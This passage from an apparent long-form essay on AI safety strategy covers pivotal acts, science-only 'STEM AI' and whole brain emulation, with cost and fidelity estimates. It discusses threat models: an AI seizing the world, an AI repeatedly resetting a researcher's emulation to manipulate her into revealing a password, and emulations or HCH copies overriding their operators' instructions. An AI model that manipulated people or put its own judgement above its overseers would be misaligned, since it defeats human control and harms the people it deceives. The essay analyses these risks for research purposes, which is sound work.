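The operators would also need a large lead over their rivals. Shah thought that the plan usually assumes either discontinuous progress, in which one developer suddenly gets far ahead of the rest, or a very fast rise from modest to overwhelming ability. Suppose, for example, that a technology normally takes 24 months to design and another 36 months to build, test and get approved. An AI that cuts the design time to one month reduces the total from 60 months to 37, and even instant design would only reduce it to 36.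 If the nearest rival is 18 months behind, it will have a comparable AI about halfway through the project, and that AI may be unsafe.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives similar reasons for doubting that a company with the first human-level AI could quickly turn its ideas into power. Physical products need successive designs, and the parts may not be readily available. Medical products also need human trials and regulatory approval before they can be sold. The company could automate some of this work, but much of it involves dealing with people. Competitors would also lobby vigorously to hold the company back, and the essay assumes that they would soon have such AIs too.

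These obstacles matter most for Pace's peaceful route, in which the operators gain influence by providing value. An operator who ignored customers and regulators would avoid the delays but would be using force or secrecy, which creates other enemies. Software could spread faster than a physical product, but a STEM AI's main advantage is in the physical sciences, where testing and manufacturing take the longest.

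*Foom & Doom 1* describes how a developer might get the necessary lead. It considers the possibility that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, and that once someone finds it, very little further research would produce an AI far more powerful than today's. Ability would then probably rise extremely sharply and in one place, even if the AI didn't improve itself. Nobody would have deployed an AI of this kind beforehand, even inside the developer's own organisation.

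If this is right, rivals might have no time to catch up, which is what Shah's scenario requires. But according to the essay, the AI would probably have the decisive advantage, because it could kill everyone and run the world by itself. Such fast progress would also leave the operators with no practice on weaker versions and very little time to find out whether their restrictions on its thinking worked. With slower progress, they could test more carefully but would probably have rivals close behind them.

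Byrnes's point about competitiveness is partly separate from this. An AI that has to do one extraordinary thing doesn't need to be good at sales or pleasant to use, so it could fail commercially and still be decisive. But its development needs funding. If investors can earn more from an AI that talks to customers, a developer that trains its AI only on science will have less money for chips and may fall behind in science as well. A government might pay for a STEM AI that couldn't support itself, as governments have paid for particle accelerators, but it would also expect to decide what the AI was for.

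The operators could get strategic advice from a second AI that does understand people, such as one of today's language models. This advisor could be much less capable than the STEM AI, and the operators could prevent the two from communicating. Its advice might well improve their plans, but they would again be relying on an AI that can predict what will persuade them, at the stage where a bad decision would do the most harm. They would also have to tell the advisor what the STEM AI had invented. The arrangement would lose much of the simplicity that made the original idea attractive, but keeping the knowledge of people in the weaker system may still be safer than putting everything in one system.

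### Critch's case against planning for it

Everyone else also reacts to the plan itself, possibly long before the technology exists. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised people who hoped that one trustworthy team would build a safe AI and then use it to forcibly shut down every other advanced AI project. He counted sabotage and threats as force even if nobody was hurt. He thought the arguments for such plans were flawed, and that organisations would harm themselves by adopting them.

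A team with this plan would need to hire people who could tolerate a very hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Outsiders would have good reason to distrust the team, which would make honest cooperation with other laboratories difficult. Critch also expected trouble within the team. As it grew, its members would know each other less well and find it hard to keep feeling united against everyone else. They might start to see anyone who expressed an ordinary doubt as an enemy.

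He also argued that although the world may need some way to shut down dangerous AI hardware, it doesn't follow that an AI developer should plan to do it alone and by force, because governments and other institutions might do it openly and with far more legitimacy. The developer could help by showing them convincing evidence of the danger or building tools that make agreements easier to enforce.

Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that institutions may act too late, and that a team which waits for them may lose its only chance. The strength of this reply depends on how much warning people will get. Governments will have time and reasons to respond if AI improves gradually and causes visible accidents, but they may have neither if one project suddenly gets far ahead, as in the scenario that would give a STEM AI its lead. A person's view of Critch's argument will therefore depend partly on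 how suddenly they expect AI to become powerful.

His criticism applies especially to Shah's scenario, in which a single developer gets ahead and then decides alone what nobody may build. Rivals who learned of such a plan would have an extra reason to hurry, because the winner intends to stop them. Planning the act could therefore shorten the lead it depends on. A STEM AI would make this hard to avoid, since people would have to do all the strategic work, and a plan is harder to keep secret when more people know about it.

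Critch's points are much weaker when applied to acts that don't coerce anyone. A team that hoped to develop and publish a new medical technology could describe its plans honestly to its rivals. The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require a team to attack its competitors. But the acts that look most certain to stop other AI developers are usually coercive, while the gentler ones depend on other people choosing to respond well.

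### Keeping the result safe

Joe Collman, who was also in the audience, thought the debate about taking over the world missed the hard part, because unsafe AI would still be possible even if someone took over by conventional means. When Pace suggested gaining control by providing value, Collman asked whether that would solve AI safety or only leave the person saying, "I'm in charge but there's still the problem?"

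A developer who controls every large data centre can forbid dangerous training runs, which reduces the risk but doesn't solve the problem by itself. Somebody has to enforce the rule for decades, deal with people who break it and hand over control when the first leaders retire or die. The leaders may also change their minds, or use their position for something else. Kumar and Garrabrant linked their worry about giving people superintelligent tools to what the researcher Wei Dai called the human-safety problem, roughly that people, like AI systems, may behave badly in situations far outside their experience. Controlling the world's computing power would be such a situation.

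Shah was less worried about this stage, at least as a reason to do research now. He thought the hardest part would be getting a developer with good values to build the AI. If that developer had carried out a pivotal act, it could presumably take its time over the remaining safety problems, including whether and how to let AI systems model people. Research on the later stages could still be useful beforehand if it helped persuade developers to follow the plan.

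One commenter on the 2019 essay similarly thought that a good pivotal act would give people time. The first powerful AI would only have to provide something, perhaps molecular nanotechnology, that let people think long and carefully enough to build the more ambitious system safely, and it could do this without knowing what humanity ultimately wants. Another commenter thought that the first such AI should aim for an acceptable course rather than the best one, because people can keep improving an acceptable course.

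Nanotechnology alone doesn't delay dangerous AI. If every developer gets it, they can all build faster computers, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner. If only one group has it, that group still has to govern everyone else. To delay dangerous AI without a world police force, a technology would have to help careful developers more than careless ones, and it is hard to think of one that does.

A discovery about AI safety might come closer to being decisive. The audience member who had asked about decision theory suggested that an AI could perhaps solve the safety problem by thinking about agents in general, without knowing that humans exist. Hubinger, however, thought that a STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research. If such an AI did find a method that made any powerful AI safe and had almost no drawbacks, most developers would have little reason to refuse it, and nobody would need to force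 them. But they would have to understand the method well enough to trust it, and one careless developer could still leave it out. The AI would also need the general knowledge of agents that a strict ban would exclude.

The other way to help careful people is to give them more time to think, relative to how fast everyone else is building AI. Whole brain emulation attracts so much attention as a candidate because it might do this directly. Emulations of people whose judgement others already had some reason to trust could do more work in the same time if they ran on a faster computer.

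## Whole brain emulation as the pivotal act

In the emulation plan, a STEM AI would help build a brain scanner, develop a method for turning a scan into a program, and build computers to run the program. The emulations would supply the judgement, and would think about AI safety much as the original people would.

Using emulations avoids having to write down human values. An emulation of a conscientious researcher should have that researcher's conscience, even if nobody can say exactly what a conscience is. Emulations would also know how governments and rivals tend to behave, so they could plan the parts of a pivotal act that depend on other people's reactions.

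### From one brain to a research team

The plan starts with a volunteer who has died or is willing to die, because every known way of recording a brain in enough detail destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it up and image each piece finely enough to see which neurons connect to which. The resulting scan is a still picture, so they also need a functional model, a set of equations for how each neuron responds to incoming signals and how it changes with experience. They combine the scan and the model in a program, connect it to a virtual body and run it. If the emulation works, they can copy it like any other file, run the copies on faster computers and ask them to work on AI safety.

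In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested turning Jupiter into a supercomputer, inventing scanning technology and running a literal HCH. He called the plan silly and mentioned it only to be concrete, but he thought a literal HCH would be much safer than iterated amplification. Iterated amplification only approximates HCH, and the training may go wrong. He said only computing power and technology separate the two, and a STEM AI might be able to supply both.

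A literal HCH needs a rule for when to stop consulting, or a question could circulate forever. For example, if everyone answers "whatever my copy says", then any answer is consistent with the rules. Garrabrant described a remedy in which each question comes with a budget. Someone who receives 10¹⁰⁰ units can pass on a question with half of that, the next person can pass on a quarter, and so on. After 333 halvings, less than one unit remains, and whoever receives the question has to answer it alone.

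Donald Hobson asked why anyone would bother with this structure. He said that with such powerful computers, one could copy a group of AI safety researchers into a virtual village and let them work for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside. Garrabrant said, without elaborating, that this was similar to HCH but different.

One practical difference is how long each emulation has to last. In HCH, each copy gives a single answer, so it might work with emulations that behave like the original for only a few minutes. Hobson's villagers would have to learn, remember and change their minds for a century. Short-lived emulations would be much easier to build, but it isn't clear that many people who each think for a minute could do better research than today's language models.

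The researcher David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, made the most concrete proposal. He discussed it with the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the dialogue's host in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue. The host said the plan was appealing because it would run alignment researchers faster, whereas other plans try to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. Davidad thought it might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding.

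### How fast they would have to run

To fit 1,000 years of thought into one year, an emulation has to run at 1,000 times the speed of a brain. Hobson's village is far more demanding. A year contains about 105,000 periods of five minutes, so the villagers would have to run at

100 × 105,000 ≈ 10.5 million

times real time.

Extra copies can only partly make up for a lack of speed. A thousand emulations at ordinary speed do 1,000 years of work in a year, but none of them has thought for longer than a year. They could check a thousand separate proofs, but would be much less useful for research in which each idea depends on the one before.

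Emulations that need anything from the outside world will also have to wait for it. Suppose a tenth of a safety researcher's time goes on experiments that run no faster for an emulation than for anyone else. At 1,000 times real time, the emulation finishes the whole job only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

times as fast. Purely mathematical research would suffer less from this, which may be one reason why the idea appeals to people who think that alignment is mainly a theoretical problem.

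The speed of light also limits how fast an emulation can run. A detailed simulation typically updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond. At 1,000 times real time, the computer has a tenth of a microsecond for each update, in which light travels about 30 metres. At Hobson's speed it has about ten trillionths of a second, in which light travels 3 millimetres. Distant parts of a brain take roughly ten milliseconds to exchange a signal, so signals wouldn't all have to cross the machine within one update. But at Hobson's speed those ten milliseconds shrink to about a billionth of a second, so the whole machine would have to be less than about 30 centimetres across. Hobson assumed incredibly powerful nano-computers, and his village would need them to run at that speed. Present chips lose a lot of time passing data to each other, and could probably run an emulation at a few times real speed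 at most.

### What a scan has to record

A brain contains far more chemistry than anyone could measure, so davidad began by arguing that a scan needs to capture only the membranes and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. People react within a fraction of a second, and individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else in quick thinking must therefore be electrical, and in living tissue voltages exist only across membranes.

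Davidad thought people often go too far with this argument and conclude the shapes and connections of neurons are enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that turn chemical signals into electrical ones and affect those electrical signals. He expected that a scan would have to measure the density of at least dozens of these proteins, by attaching a distinguishable fluorescent label to each kind. He gave about a 70% chance that the proteins would be an obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, would be.

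A reader objected that most useful thinking takes more than five minutes and may depend on slower changes that the argument leaves out. Davidad had reportedly acknowledged a related problem, that an emulation might resemble H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery. Someone in that condition can answer a short question but can't pursue a research programme.

When the host asked for a cost estimate, davidad worked one out on the spot. It relied on expansion microscopy, a technique that swells preserved tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can see the details. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Tissue that swells 11 times in each direction grows 11³ = 1,331 times in volume, to about 1.9 cubic metres. A fast microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.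 Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, which means

1.9 × 10¹⁴ / 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 600,000 microscopes.

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion, not including research or salaries. The host estimated that the whole project would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion.

If researchers could infer the proteins from the sizes and shapes of cells and synapses, they could scan the brain with X-rays from a particle accelerator instead. X-rays penetrate deeply and scan much faster, but they can't distinguish many labels. Davidad estimated that 300 X-ray beamlines could then scan the brain in ten years for about $3 billion. Nobody knows yet whether size and shape are enough. To test this, researchers first have to measure the proteins with expensive labelling, at least in samples from each part of the brain.

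One participant worried more about the research process than about any single measurement. If a simulation disagrees with the living tissue, the cause may be the program, the scan, the original recording, or something nobody knew about. Davidad suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid while it was alive, scan it afterwards, and see whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording.

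### The state of the art

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and modelling them on a computer. Maximilian Schons, who led the work, gives the main findings in two essays. The table follows the first, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which describes the field in October 2025.

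| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest share of neurons recorded at once | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete for several individuals | about 50% | Whole nervous system, with limited and often inaccurate movement |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | In progress | about 80% | Responses to moving images |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for one female and one male | about 1% | Feeding and grooming |
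| Mouse | about 70 million | About a cubic millimetre imaged | about 2% | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | None | close to 0% | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal at once while telling the individual cells apart. This is difficult even in the worm C. elegans, for which scientists have had a wiring map since 1986. A crawling worm twists too quickly for microscopes and software to follow its neurons, so the best recordings come from worms that can't move. Recordings matter because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but leaves out most of the numbers that determine how strongly and quickly each neuron responds.

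The fruit fly model shows what a good map of a brain's wiring can achieve. Researchers at Berkeley built the model from the wiring of a real fly's brain and fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons. The activity that spread through the model matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. However, Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model can't fly, court or learn.

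The human model is much cruder. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of its leader's brain, although MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, which is 120 times slower than real time. An emulation running at 1,000 times real time would have to be 120,000 times faster than this simulation and much more detailed.

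Mapping has improved the most. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting errors in a map of a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, on top of $200–300 million for the images. Schons now thinks mapping a whole mouse brain might take about five years and $100 million. Google has software that cuts the human correction work by a factor of about 80, and other researchers are labelling neurons in different colours so that computers can tell them apart more easily.

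Schons extrapolates that a first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He optimistically estimates that a convincing human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, assuming that emulations of insects or young fish succeed first and a mouse follows in the 2030s. He adds that the human project might cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which would mean finishing between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

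These estimates are for emulating a generic human brain rather than a particular person's. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first emulations would lack any one person's memories and personality. That would remove much of the reason for choosing emulation as a pivotal act. People can trust a particular researcher because they have watched her behave well for thirty years, but a generic emulation has no such record.

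### Whether emulations would keep their goals

Even if the technology works and the first emulation is an accurate copy of someone whom others trusted, the emulation would live in very different circumstances from hers. Her good character is evidence about how she behaves at ordinary speed, among friends and colleagues, with limited power.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that if it became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect her and wouldn't want any improved version of itself to harm her. He also thinks near-perfect loyalty is possible for some people, though not all. He allows for exceptions, such as an emulation that is tortured or run 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane.

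That last exception is awkward for a plan that depends on speed. At 1,000 times real time, an emulation lives through about 19 years in a week. If it sends the original a question and she replies the next morning, it may have waited more than a year for the answer. Hobson's village would at least give it company at its own speed, which a researcher run alone would lack.

Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original unless someone works to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying her just to know what she currently wants. After that week, she would have aged seven days and the emulation 19 years. Some of the change might be an improvement, since people often grow wiser with age, but nobody outside would have time to find out before the emulation had aged another decade.

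A pivotal act also requires more than loyalty to one person. Wyeth is interested in aligning an AI with a single individual, and he doesn't believe that human values in general exist. Everyone else would want to know whether the emulation also cared about them. An emulation that faithfully carried out the wishes of a selfish original could be a disaster for the rest of the world.

Joe Collman raised a different problem in the 2021 discussion. He imagined asking an enormous HCH whether it likes bananas. The person at the top can consult copies who can answer almost anything, and may feel it would be wrong to reply "yes" when the same message could explain how to save thousands of lives. The user would then get whatever the HCH considered more important. Collman thought that with enough reflection, nearly everyone would start to do whatever seemed best for the world instead of following instructions.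 By his rough calculation, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars out of our reach every second, so someone thinking this way could see even a short delay as an enormous loss.

Shah replied that the people in an HCH should be trying to do what the user wants, and that an HCH whose answers dismay its user has failed. Garrabrant thought most of them would realise they could help best by doing as they were asked. He said he wouldn't build an HCH out of Collman if Collman would really behave as he described. Hobson added that someone given a small chemistry problem can assume other copies are already dealing with the large questions, so the most useful thing to do is solve the problem.

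Hobson's answer works well if the question at the top is important and the person at the bottom believes it is, but less well if the emulations disagree with their operators about what is important. The operators might ask for a method of making AI safe, and the emulations might conclude after a century of thought that the operators shouldn't be in charge of it. The emulations might be right, but anyone who had agreed to the plan because it left people in control would have rejected that conclusion.

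Large groups may also go wrong even when each member is sound. Hobson expected a small HCH of accurate copies to roughly preserve human values, but he thought a very large one would fill up with ideas that had survived only because they spread well. Charlie Steiner, another member of the audience, worried similarly about any system that keeps feeding its answers back into itself, since it may settle on whichever answer is best at reproducing itself.

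Emulations have one advantage over other AI systems. As a participant in the dialogue about davidad's proposal observed, we understand roughly how human minds work, and when they fail they usually fail in human ways. A colleague would probably recognise that an emulated friend was exhausted, bitter or drunk with power, but nobody has comparable experience with an artificial network. This advantage depends on an accurate copy. Drugs and lack of sleep change people's mood and judgement through small chemical effects, and slightly wrong rules for an emulation's synapses might do the same. Checking for such errors would require a good understanding of the original person.

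### Whether superhuman AI would come first

Without help from advanced AI, emulation will probably arrive too late. Many AI researchers expect AI to surpass people in most intellectual work well before the late 2040s. Schons took up the subject mainly because of the risks from AI. He hoped that transferring thought and behaviour directly from brains into AI models would make the models share more of our values. He is now less certain because AI has developed so quickly.

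People who favour STEM AI can answer that their AI would do the research and make emulation possible before the late 2040s, though it couldn't speed up every step equally. Tracing neurons through images is a computing task and is already becoming much faster. But neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and tissue takes weeks to prepare. A careful team would also emulate a mouse, and perhaps a monkey, before destroying a human brain. Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, each of which can fail.

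Suppose a team with a STEM AI needs six months to learn the rules that neurons follow, three months to test them on a mouse, and twelve months to scan and assemble a human brain. That adds up to 21 months if nothing goes wrong, so an 18-month lead over the nearest rival would run out before the first emulation was running.

The emulations would then have to be worth running. Schons estimates that even a simple simulation of a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $40,000 an hour. For the cost of one emulation running at ordinary human speed, its operators could hire 200 living experts at $200 an hour. An emulation would be better value only if it ran much faster than a person or copied somebody so exceptional that 200 other experts couldn't replace her. A STEM AI might design much cheaper computers, but rivals could use those computers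 to train more powerful AIs.

Emulations would also compete with ordinary AI for the work. The human brain evolved to fit inside a skull and run on very little energy, and much of it controls breathing, movement and digestion, so it would be surprising if copying all of it were the cheapest way to get good research. The case for emulation therefore has to rest on trust rather than on the need for more intelligent labour. If people trusted no AI to do safety research, they might accept a slower and more expensive researcher because it was human. Otherwise, they would have little reason to wait for emulations.

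### The danger of getting halfway

Some critics think that a finished emulation would be very good for humanity but that research towards one is harmful, because researchers must learn to emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one. A part might be a patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, or a single neuron that changes with experience exactly as a real one does. AI developers could enlarge such a part and train it for their own purposes, and the result might learn as powerfully as a brain does without having any of a person's decency. These critics think that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of whole brain emulation would be bad, and that most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

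Invented figures show what the argument depends on. Say a project has a 10% chance of producing a trustworthy emulation in time, which would raise the chance of a good future by 30 percentage points. It has a 60% chance of producing only useful parts, which would lower the chance of a good future by 5 points because dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected change is

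0.1 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.

The project is worth doing if the parts do half as much damage and clearly harmful if they do twice as much, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The critics are also suspicious of shortcuts. Researchers who lack data about some process in the brain may be tempted to train that part of the program until the whole emulation performs well. Each such shortcut makes the emulation more capable but weakens the reason for trusting it, because many processes would perform well and the brain uses only one of them. The emulation might resemble a person for half a minute, then gradually turn into something else as it learned.

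Defenders of emulation research reply that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience, so a partly emulated mouse would hardly matter to them. This is a good reply for now, but the emulation plan assumes that brains still have some important ability that AI lacks. Otherwise, emulations would have nothing special to contribute. If that ability exists, researchers will probably reproduce it in a computer before they can emulate a complete, trustworthy person.

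Steve Byrnes, who had questioned Garrabrant about what an AI without human models could achieve, agrees that a project to build a full human emulation would be harmful by default, but he is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's wiring. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he thinks AI developers would learn little more from a complete map about how the cortex works. It could reveal much more about the small, irregular groups of cells elsewhere in the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. Understanding these cells might help people build an AI with a good disposition, even if nobody ever emulates a whole brain.

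Secrecy would reduce the danger if a single team could complete a whole brain emulation without releasing any results. The critics think this is unrealistic for a project that needs many specialists for many years. A STEM AI would weaken their objection, because it could replace many of the specialists and shorten the work. But it couldn't hide a factory full of microscopes, and the people who ran them would know what the team was doing.

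### Emulation after an international halt

Most of these difficulties come from the race with other AI developers. If an international agreement had already halted the development of more powerful AI, emulations could still be useful even if they arrived late, cost a great deal and ran only a little faster than people. Wyeth reaches a similar view. He would like to live in a world of competing emulations, but he expects them to be much less efficient than AI systems built by present methods. If people pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research, he thinks emulations could speed up alignment research perhaps a hundredfold. Without a pause, the emulations would have to find a safe way to make themselves far more intelligent, which he considers very hard.

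Halting AI first doesn't entirely answer the critics. A halt would have to restrict research into new and more powerful learning methods, and a serious attempt to emulate the brain would be such research. Inspectors would have to decide whether a laboratory modelling a mouse's cortex was preparing for emulation or evading the ban.

It is also unclear how much people should spend on emulation before a halt exists. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and emulation would take ten years from the start of the halt. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If earlier research saves a year, the chance becomes 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That gain of four percentage points would be valuable, but only if the world agrees to a halt. The gain is smaller if the halt is very stable, because the emulations would arrive in time anyway. It is also smaller if the halt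 is so fragile that it would almost certainly collapse before they were ready.

In this version of the plan, the halt achieves most of what a pivotal act is meant to achieve. Emulation could still make a temporary success permanent. Agreements between governments break down, but if the emulations found a reliable way to make powerful AI safe, people would still have it after the agreement ended.

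A serious agreement to halt AI development would presumably also forbid the AI that was supposed to make emulation possible, because an AI that could invent brain scanners and new kinds of computer would be among the most powerful in the world. Emulation would then have to come from ordinary neuroscience, on something like Schons's timetable, and the halt might have to last several decades. Governments could make an exception for a STEM AI, but their inspectors would need a reliable way to confirm that it was thinking only about science.

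## Why emulation brings human modelling back

Emulation appeals to supporters of STEM AI because the emulations, and not the AI, would supply the knowledge of people. But somebody has to turn a dead volunteer's brain into a working program and then decide whether the program still thinks as she did. If the AI does this, it may need the very knowledge that its developers wanted to keep from it. The argument has three premises:

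- An emulation is itself a human model, and a far more detailed one than any network trained on people's opinions.
- Whoever builds an emulation needs rules for how human neurons respond to signals and change with experience.
- Whoever approves an emulation needs a standard for which differences from the original brain matter, and that standard depends on what people value.

If all three are true, nobody can produce a trustworthy emulation without modelling humans at some point. It doesn't follow that the AI has to do the modelling. An engineer can build a printing press for psychology textbooks without knowing any psychology, and perhaps an AI can help build emulations in the same way.

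It's hard to dispute that an emulation is a human model. Anyone who wants to know how the volunteer would answer a letter can give it to her emulation and read the reply. On Shah's scale from 0 to 10, an accurate emulation scores 10, at least for one person. But if it runs on a computer that the AI can't reach, it isn't part of the AI. The other two premises matter more, because they concern what the AI has to know to help.

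### From cells to a person

The rules for a neuron don't resemble psychology. In a common simplified version, the neuron adds up the signals it receives, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. Further rules describe how its synapses get stronger or weaker. An AI could learn millions of facts about how an hour of particular signals affects a neuron of a given type and state, and still not know that people resent being interrupted.

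These rules are probably much the same from one person to the next, since people differ mostly in their wiring. An AI that had only the rules couldn't predict a volunteer's opinions, just as someone who understands transistors couldn't use that knowledge to guess what is in a stranger's emails.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum examines this hope in *Everything and More* (2022). He quotes Anders Sandberg's view that researchers can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, so long as they understand its parts and how they interact. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom want the copy to include all the brain's "relevant" properties, and Mandelbaum asks which properties those are. A wiring map leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. Even in the worm C. elegans, such chemicals can act on every neuron and synapse. In people, drugs can quickly bring on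 sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring.

A defender of emulation can add the chemicals to the model. Mandelbaum replies that each finer level of detail gives researchers more to measure and understand, and that the project would look hopeless for a long time if they had to copy every molecule.

Extra chemical detail doesn't by itself teach a STEM AI about people, but there is a further problem because researchers often find out which chemistry matters by studying people. Doctors know that serotonin affects mood because drugs that act on it change how patients feel. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers needed people's memory scores to link a common variant of this gene to better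 working memory. An AI that knew nothing about mood or memory could work out that a chemical makes certain neurons fire more often, but not whether that affects anything people care about.

By contrast, an AI with a scan of one particular brain, the rules and enough computing power can run the emulation. It doesn't have to understand why the volunteer thinks as she does, because it can show her emulation a message, record the reply, then reset the emulation and try a different message. At 1,000 times real time, a one-minute conversation takes 0.06 seconds, so in one minute the AI could try 1,000 ways of asking her for a password and keep whichever worked. Her emulation would remember none of the failed attempts, an advantage no human con artist has had. Some of what worked on her would fail on other people, but the operators are likely to be her colleagues and to have a good deal in common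 with her.

An AI that understands cells can predict how the scanned volunteer would behave by running the emulation, though this wouldn't explain the behaviour. If the AI has the scan and the rules for how cells behave but no computer large enough to run the emulation, it can't predict what the volunteer would say, even though all of it follows from what the AI already has. That protection would last only until somebody gave the AI a bigger computer, and in the emulation plan the AI is supposed to be designing one.

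### Which errors matter

Every emulation will differ from the brain it copies, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, describes the problem in general terms. Take a physical process D that would produce something valuable if it ran for long enough, such as a trusted researcher thinking for 1,000 years. The task is to compute a simulation of it, S_D, that runs faster. He calls the simulation adequate if

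|expected value from using S_D − expected value from using D| < ε,

where ε is a small margin. The condition is about value, so physical accuracy alone doesn't settle it. His example is an AI that uploads a person but makes a tiny systematic error in how it models serotonin, and the error turns the person into a psychopath. Another emulation might contain much larger errors that left her character as it was.

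The AI can't get around this by requiring the emulation to behave exactly like the brain, because a brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. For example, if a difference of one part in a trillion doubled every tenth of a second, it would be as large as the signal itself after 40 doublings, or four seconds. Even an excellent emulation would soon be thinking different thoughts from the original, just as the original would have if the room had been slightly warmer.

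Requiring an emulation to preserve what the brain computes doesn't specify which properties it must preserve. Yudkowsky points out that one can describe a brain as computing many things, including whether the number of synapse activations so far is odd or even. An emulation could get that right and lose the volunteer's honesty. People would call the result a failure because they care about honesty and not about whether the count is odd or even. They couldn't learn from any measurement of the brain which of the two to care about.

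Yudkowsky hoped that a simpler standard might be enough. An AI that has to avoid all large side effects might not need to know which effects are bad, as it would if it had to avoid only the bad ones. Similarly, a strict enough notion of a "faithful" simulation could rule out the serotonin error along with many harmless errors, without the AI having to know which were harmless. The standard would still have to let the AI simulate something coarser than individual quarks, or the emulation would be too slow to be useful.

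He would prefer the AI to check faithfulness on small pieces: single neurons, the synapses between them, and at most two connected cortical columns, which are small groups of neurons in the brain's outer layer. If every piece behaves correctly, perhaps the whole brain will too. The AI would then never have to think about a whole person.

The trouble is that small errors can add up. Imagine a million synapses, each of which releases the wrong amount of serotonin by about 1%. If the errors are random, some too high and some too low, they mostly cancel, and the average error is about

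1% / √1,000,000 = 0.001%.

If every synapse releases 1% too much neurotransmitter, the average error is 1%, a thousand times larger. Yet both brains would pass a test that checks one synapse at a time and allows errors of 1%.

The AI could also check whether the errors lean in the same direction. But there are a huge number of groups of synapses to check, such as those that use serotonin, those in one region, or those on neurons that respond to strangers' faces. If the AI examined 1,000 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it would get about 50 alarms from a sound emulation. It would then need some way of telling which alarms mattered.

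A more demanding solution is to make each error so small that the errors would do no harm even if they were all in the same direction. Somebody would still have to know how much a person's serotonin can rise before her character changes, but that can be a human researcher, who gives the AI a limit of, say, 0.01% without explaining where the number came from. The AI would learn a few bits of information about people and almost nothing that it could use against them. The standard for faithfulness depends on human values, but the AI may only need to be told the resulting limit.

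Paul Christiano suggested a different test in a comment on *Faithful simulation*. One AI builds the model, and another equally competent AI tries to tell it from the real system by comparing their inputs and outputs. If the second AI can't tell them apart, the model is good enough. Chaos isn't a problem, since the outputs don't have to match exactly. Christiano guessed that a powerful AI would probably find a really important difference easily, and that Yudkowsky would think this far too hard to rely on.

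Either way, a STEM AI couldn't use the test on a whole person. An AI that can tell a woman from a nearly perfect imitation of her has an extremely good human model, and so does an AI that can build an imitation to fool it. Developers could use the test on a piece of cortex instead, where the second AI would only have to recognise realistic patterns of firing. But then they would again be testing small pieces and hoping the errors don't add up.

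### What a clean test record proves

The alternative is to run the finished emulation and see how it behaves. Linssen and Koene, who work for a foundation that promotes brain emulation, discuss possible tests. Some would compare the activity of the simulated network with that of living brains. This can reveal software faults, such as neurons that fire in step only because the program updates them too rarely. Other tests would measure the emulated person's memory, planning, language and social understanding, and check whether she remembers particular events from her life. The aim is to match the original, so a dyslexic volunteer's emulation should also be dyslexic.

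There is no standard set of such tests, and Linssen and Koene think that even a comprehensive set could show only that an emulation had failed, not that it had succeeded. They also expect losing one's body to change a person's desires and goals, so a changed answer may come from a fault in the program or from a normal reaction to the loss. They therefore suggest testing an emulation immediately after the upload. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would miss faults that take months to develop.

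Passing a great many tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Let p be the chance that the emulation does something seriously wrong in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still gives a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

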